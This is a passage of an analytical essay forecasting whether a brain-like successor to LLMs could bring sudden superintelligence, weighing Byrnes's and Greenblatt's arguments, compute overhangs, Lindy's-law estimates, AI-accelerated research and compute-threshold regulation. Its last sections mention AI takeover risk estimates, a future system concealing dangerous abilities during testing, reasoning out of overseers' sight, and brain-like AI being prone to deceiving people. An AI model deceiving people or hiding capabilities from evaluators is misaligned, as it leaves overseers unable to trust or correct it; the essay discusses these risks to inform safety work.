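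Step 4 is more plausible than it sounds, for a reason Byrnes partly gives. A new method gets little attention until it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do a great deal. By late 2026, a system that clearly outdid them at intellectual work would be close to superhuman almost by definition. But then we can infer little from the short gap about how long the method would spend below that level. Specialists could watch it improve for years while everybody else ignored it.

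### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, answered Byrnes in the comments. He argues that someone will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. People will probably combine that version with LLMs or other existing techniques, so its first gains will show up as part of the existing trend. Even a method very different from LLMs should take some time to pass through the range of human ability. The first version that works at all will probably need an enormous amount of compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, a system on a far larger cluster will be automating big parts of AI research.

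This applies a general argument that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in 2018. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which people would notice. He argued that a system's speed, its size and the ability to copy it can make up for its other weaknesses, so developers will use those advantages before the system is as clever as a person.

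Byrnes replies that a gradual rise would require an obstacle that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle could be inefficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. A common estimate for the brain's lifetime compute is 10^24 FLOP, so such a version would need 10^27, which is about the size of a frontier training run in 2026. Closing the gap would then take a little over six years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or three years if it improved tenfold a year.

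They also disagree about whether the new method could be combined with LLMs. Greenblatt thinks a brain-like system would do better if it were given 10^26 FLOP of training on good human examples, even though people don't learn that way. Byrnes expects such imitation to hinder the system's understanding. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that LLM developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. The history of AI supports Greenblatt's view, because vision, translation and chess all went through a hybrid stage, but it can't settle the question because nobody has a brain-like method to try.

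Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's method should also come in useful pieces. That doesn't quite follow for engineers who copy the finished product. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in, even though the engine's inventors had working versions all along. Byrnes expects something similar once researchers understand the brain in outline, because they could then use about 100,000 neuroscience papers to fill in the details.

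Greenblatt doesn't dismiss sudden change. In 2025 he gave these rough probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped group | 3% |
| A jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
| A jump of that size at any time before very advanced superintelligence | 20% |
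| LLMs are the main route to fully automated AI research, if AGI comes before 2035 | 65% |

He equates two years of progress with about a 400-fold increase in effective compute. AlexNet's jump was larger than two years of progress, but only in image recognition, and a jump across all of AI is much harder to achieve. AI Impacts' survey of technologies also suggests that large jumps in overall usefulness are rare.

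Greenblatt counts the huge investment in AI as mild evidence for the gradual view, which predicted it, while the sudden view implied little about it. He weighs this evidence at two to one in favor of the gradual view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then give the sudden one a 33 percent chance, while someone who had been 95 percent sure of it should still be about 90 percent sure. This helps explain why the boom hasn't changed the minds of many people who were already committed to a view.

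### AlphaGo Zero and the human range

Go offers one measurement of how fast a method can pass through the human range. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. After 15 hours of training it had an Elo rating of about 2400, which Greenblatt equates with the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours it had reached 4000, somewhat above the best. If the field has 100,000 to a million players, he puts the difference at about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill. Training had used 40/15, or 2.7, times as much compute by then, so a tenfold increase would bring

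1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations

Greenblatt rounds this to 4 and treats it as the top of a range from 2 to 4. Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, because developers change the training settings toward the end and choose a network size that suits the full run. The larger, final version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. The original AlphaGo, which started from human games, probably improved more slowly too.

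A system that matches a skilled person is 2 standard deviations above the median human. To be far superhuman, say 3 standard deviations above the best human and 7.5 above the median, it would have to gain another 5.5 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that this takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. The exact figures depend on how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds. The last column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the round figure that Genewein's group uses.

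| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Compute needed | Time at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 68 times | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 560 times | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 4.6 years |

Greenblatt expects a return of about 1.2 for AI in general by the time systems match top humans, so he thinks the passage will take longer than it did in Go. Go is probably one of the faster cases, because a board game gives perfect feedback and a program can play millions of games a day.

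Byrnes also draws on Go, but compares LLMs to the programs that played respectably before AlphaGo's better method replaced them. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies LLMs would first automate much human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That change would be fast, but very different from a small group building a superintelligence on ten chips.

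### What existing data centers would change

Those times apply if a laboratory has to wait for its compute to grow. But a laboratory that finds the new method in small experiments already owns the hardware for a much larger run. That hardware would be an overhang, like the home computers and telephone lines that were in place before the Web.

Astral Codex Ten argues that a compute overhang would make the next change of method faster than the last. ChatGPT came out five years after the Transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. The arithmetic supports this. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed, does about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. It could repeat GPT-3's training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in roughly two hours and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

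After a small experiment succeeded, a laboratory would train a series of larger models to find the right settings before attempting its largest run. Some ideas would fail along the way, as Paino says many did at OpenAI. Engineers would also have to write software that spreads the work over thousands of chips, and a method that has to take its steps in order, as the LSTM did, might use those chips inefficiently. It still seems realistic that a laboratory could go from a convincing small result to a frontier-sized model in several months. It could then offer the model to customers through products they already use.

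The size of the jump depends on the scale at which the method first works. If it works at a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, the laboratory can scale it up a thousandfold, which more than covers Greenblatt's 30- to 300-fold range in one step. If it only starts to work at frontier scale, as he expects, the laboratory is already using the compute overhang, and progress has to wait for new chips or better efficiency. Plentiful hardware could therefore make the change smoother, because a laboratory can run an inefficient early version that it could not have run ten years ago.

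Byrnes thinks the overhang matters most after training. A common estimate is that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly as much as one H100. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, so they could have run very roughly 16 million human-level systems. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions, because he thinks each system would need less compute than that estimate implies.

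### How long Lindy's law says to wait

The waiting times given earlier from Lindy's law follow from the single assumption that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a method's period of dominance.

Suppose the reign has lasted T years so far, and that this is a fraction u of the whole. The whole reign lasts T/u years, so T(1 − u)/u years remain. That is less than t whenever u is greater than T/(T + t), which has a probability of t/(T + t). Setting this probability equal to p and solving for t gives

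t = T × p/(1 − p)

The wait is T for p = 0.5 and T/3 for p = 0.25. T/3 is 3 years for the Transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning. The answer depends heavily on how large a change one has in mind. The table uses Astral Codex Ten's dates for the main advances.

| Last change of this size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
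| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

The formula implies that AGI should come soon if it needs another change as large as reasoning models, but should take most of a lifetime if it needs one as large as multi-layer networks. It doesn't show how large a change AGI needs.

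It also leaves out most of the history. On the same list, two changes at least as large as the Transformer came in the 59 years after 1967. If such changes arrive at a constant average rate, the median wait is 20 years, with a 25 percent chance of one within 8.5 years. Counting from 2010 instead gives one such change in 16 years, so the median wait is 11 years, with a 25 percent chance of one within 4.6 years. None of these estimates is much better than the others.

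An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that the wait for a new method will be shorter than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate. But most of the new money goes into LLMs, and the essay also says that laboratories won't risk pursuing other methods while LLMs keep improving. If so, the wait depends on when LLMs stop improving, which has little to do with how long ago the Transformer was invented.

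Lindy's law alone is not enough to support Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years, because the formula never gives that range a probability above 38 percent, whatever the value of T. The formula also estimates only when a method will be invented. The inventions behind earlier changes of method often came years before a major success, so the idea behind the next change may already be published.

### AI systems that do AI research

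AI itself might find the next method. Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change, but he now thinks extremely rapid progress is quite likely. In a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk that AI takes over during that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

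Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development. This worry doesn't depend on a hidden method. Each new model could be only somewhat better than the last, as he has always expected, and superintelligence could still arrive within a year if the models came fast enough.

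Other forecasters are less sure. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI research by AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives more than 50 percent.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from an 11-week examination of Anthropic's work by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls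 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evidence for a faster pace also comes partly from models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the released models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

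If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
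2. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers need to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement up further, to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

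The second step assumes that compute for experiments didn't also grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. The essay uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of discovery is proportional to

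labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With a fixed amount of compute, tripling the pace of research takes 7.4 times as much labor. If compute for experiments triples too, labor only has to triple, though tripling labor alone would have raised the pace just 1.8-fold. If AI labor caused most of the past year's acceleration, research could keep accelerating without many more chips, but if compute caused most of it, research will slow whenever the supply of chips does.

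Limited compute for experiments matters even more for finding a successor to LLMs than for improving them. If the next method's advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, a company with a million AI researchers would still need a large share of its chips to see that the method was better. Byrnes's method would avoid this limit because two weeks on ten chips would be enough to test it.

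AI can also make better use of the compute it has. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. The model or expert chose the experiments, and the same AI programmer ran them all, so that coding skill wouldn't affect the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final results didn't speed up in the same way, and kept doubling about every 15 months.

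Someone looking for a successor to LLMs first has to decide which of many unpromising ideas deserves a year of work, and models seem weaker at that than at other parts of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for other researchers. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both tests measure taste by human preferences, which may be a poor guide to ideas that most experts would reject.

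Byrnes predicted that LLMs would help find the new method only as much as ordinary tools do, such as a programming library or a search engine. METR's findings suggest that this is an underestimate, even after Tadepalli's correction. If all research went twice as fast, the waits estimated from Lindy's law would halve, so there would be a 25 percent chance of a Transformer-sized change within 18 months instead of three years. But LLMs would also improve twice as fast, so a new method would have to outperform better LLMs. For now, automation probably helps improve LLMs more than it helps find a new method, because LLM research has clear targets that a program can measure.

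### What the internet implies

The internet's burst of traffic is a fair precedent for how fast a working technology can spread when the things it depends on already exist. For a successor to LLMs, data centers, paying customers and familiar apps would already be in place.

The internet, however, is a poor precedent for Byrnes's fourth step, in which a useless method becomes dominant after one last discovery. The internet was useful to its first few thousand users and grew at a measurable rate for two decades. Even the Web worked well enough for physicists from the start, and its growth showed in the NSFNET's statistics while it was still a minor service.

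Researchers could look for an early sign of a new AI method taking over by tracking how quickly minor methods improve with more compute or data, rather than how they currently rank. People who followed the early Web similarly tracked its growth rate rather than its rank. A method that improves faster can overtake one that currently performs better. This approach would have favored neural translation and the Transformer, but it would miss a method that shows no measurable results until it is nearly finished.

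Even after a sudden technical shift, most companies would need time to reorganize. Byrnes's scenario is an exception, because he expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the new method, and it might have its effects before companies reorganize around it.

### Compute thresholds and safety methods

Several laws set thresholds of training compute above which models get extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. Byrnes's human-level system, at 2 × 10^22, would use 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. Greenblatt's early version, at around 10^27, would be far above both.

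Ordinary efficiency gains already weaken such thresholds. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 needs only about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A method a thousand times more efficient would have the effect of more than six years of these gains at once. Regulators can respond to gradual gains by lowering the threshold or testing what models can do, and European law also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, but regulators have to know that the model exists.

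Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of system once its method was public, so he has little hope for rules that rely on monitoring large data centers. He is just as doubtful about restricting research papers, and notes that American export controls on an encryption algorithm failed to stop its spread and were then defeated in court. Tadepalli favors limits on compute for research, which would work much better if experiments need many chips than if they need ten. Christiano wants laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would cover a new method found in a large laboratory but not one found in a university.

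A new method could also make safety work designed for LLMs ineffective. Developers today can read the reasoning a model writes out, and can test a model before release knowing that its parameters will stay the same afterwards. A successor might reason without words. If it kept learning after release, it could fail a dangerous task during testing and work out how to do it a month later. Byrnes also expects AI built with the new method to be much more prone to deceiving people, because it wouldn't get its habits from imitating human text.

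Secure data centers, limits on what a system can reach and independent checks on its actions would carry over to a new method, because they don't depend on how the system learned. Greenblatt says most of his own safety work assumes only that developers can train the AI and that progress isn't too sudden. The second assumption matters more, because people can adapt a safety method to a new kind of system only if they get to study a weak version first. Byrnes says they might have a few months to do that, so he wants researchers to start work on brain-like systems while those still seem irrelevant.
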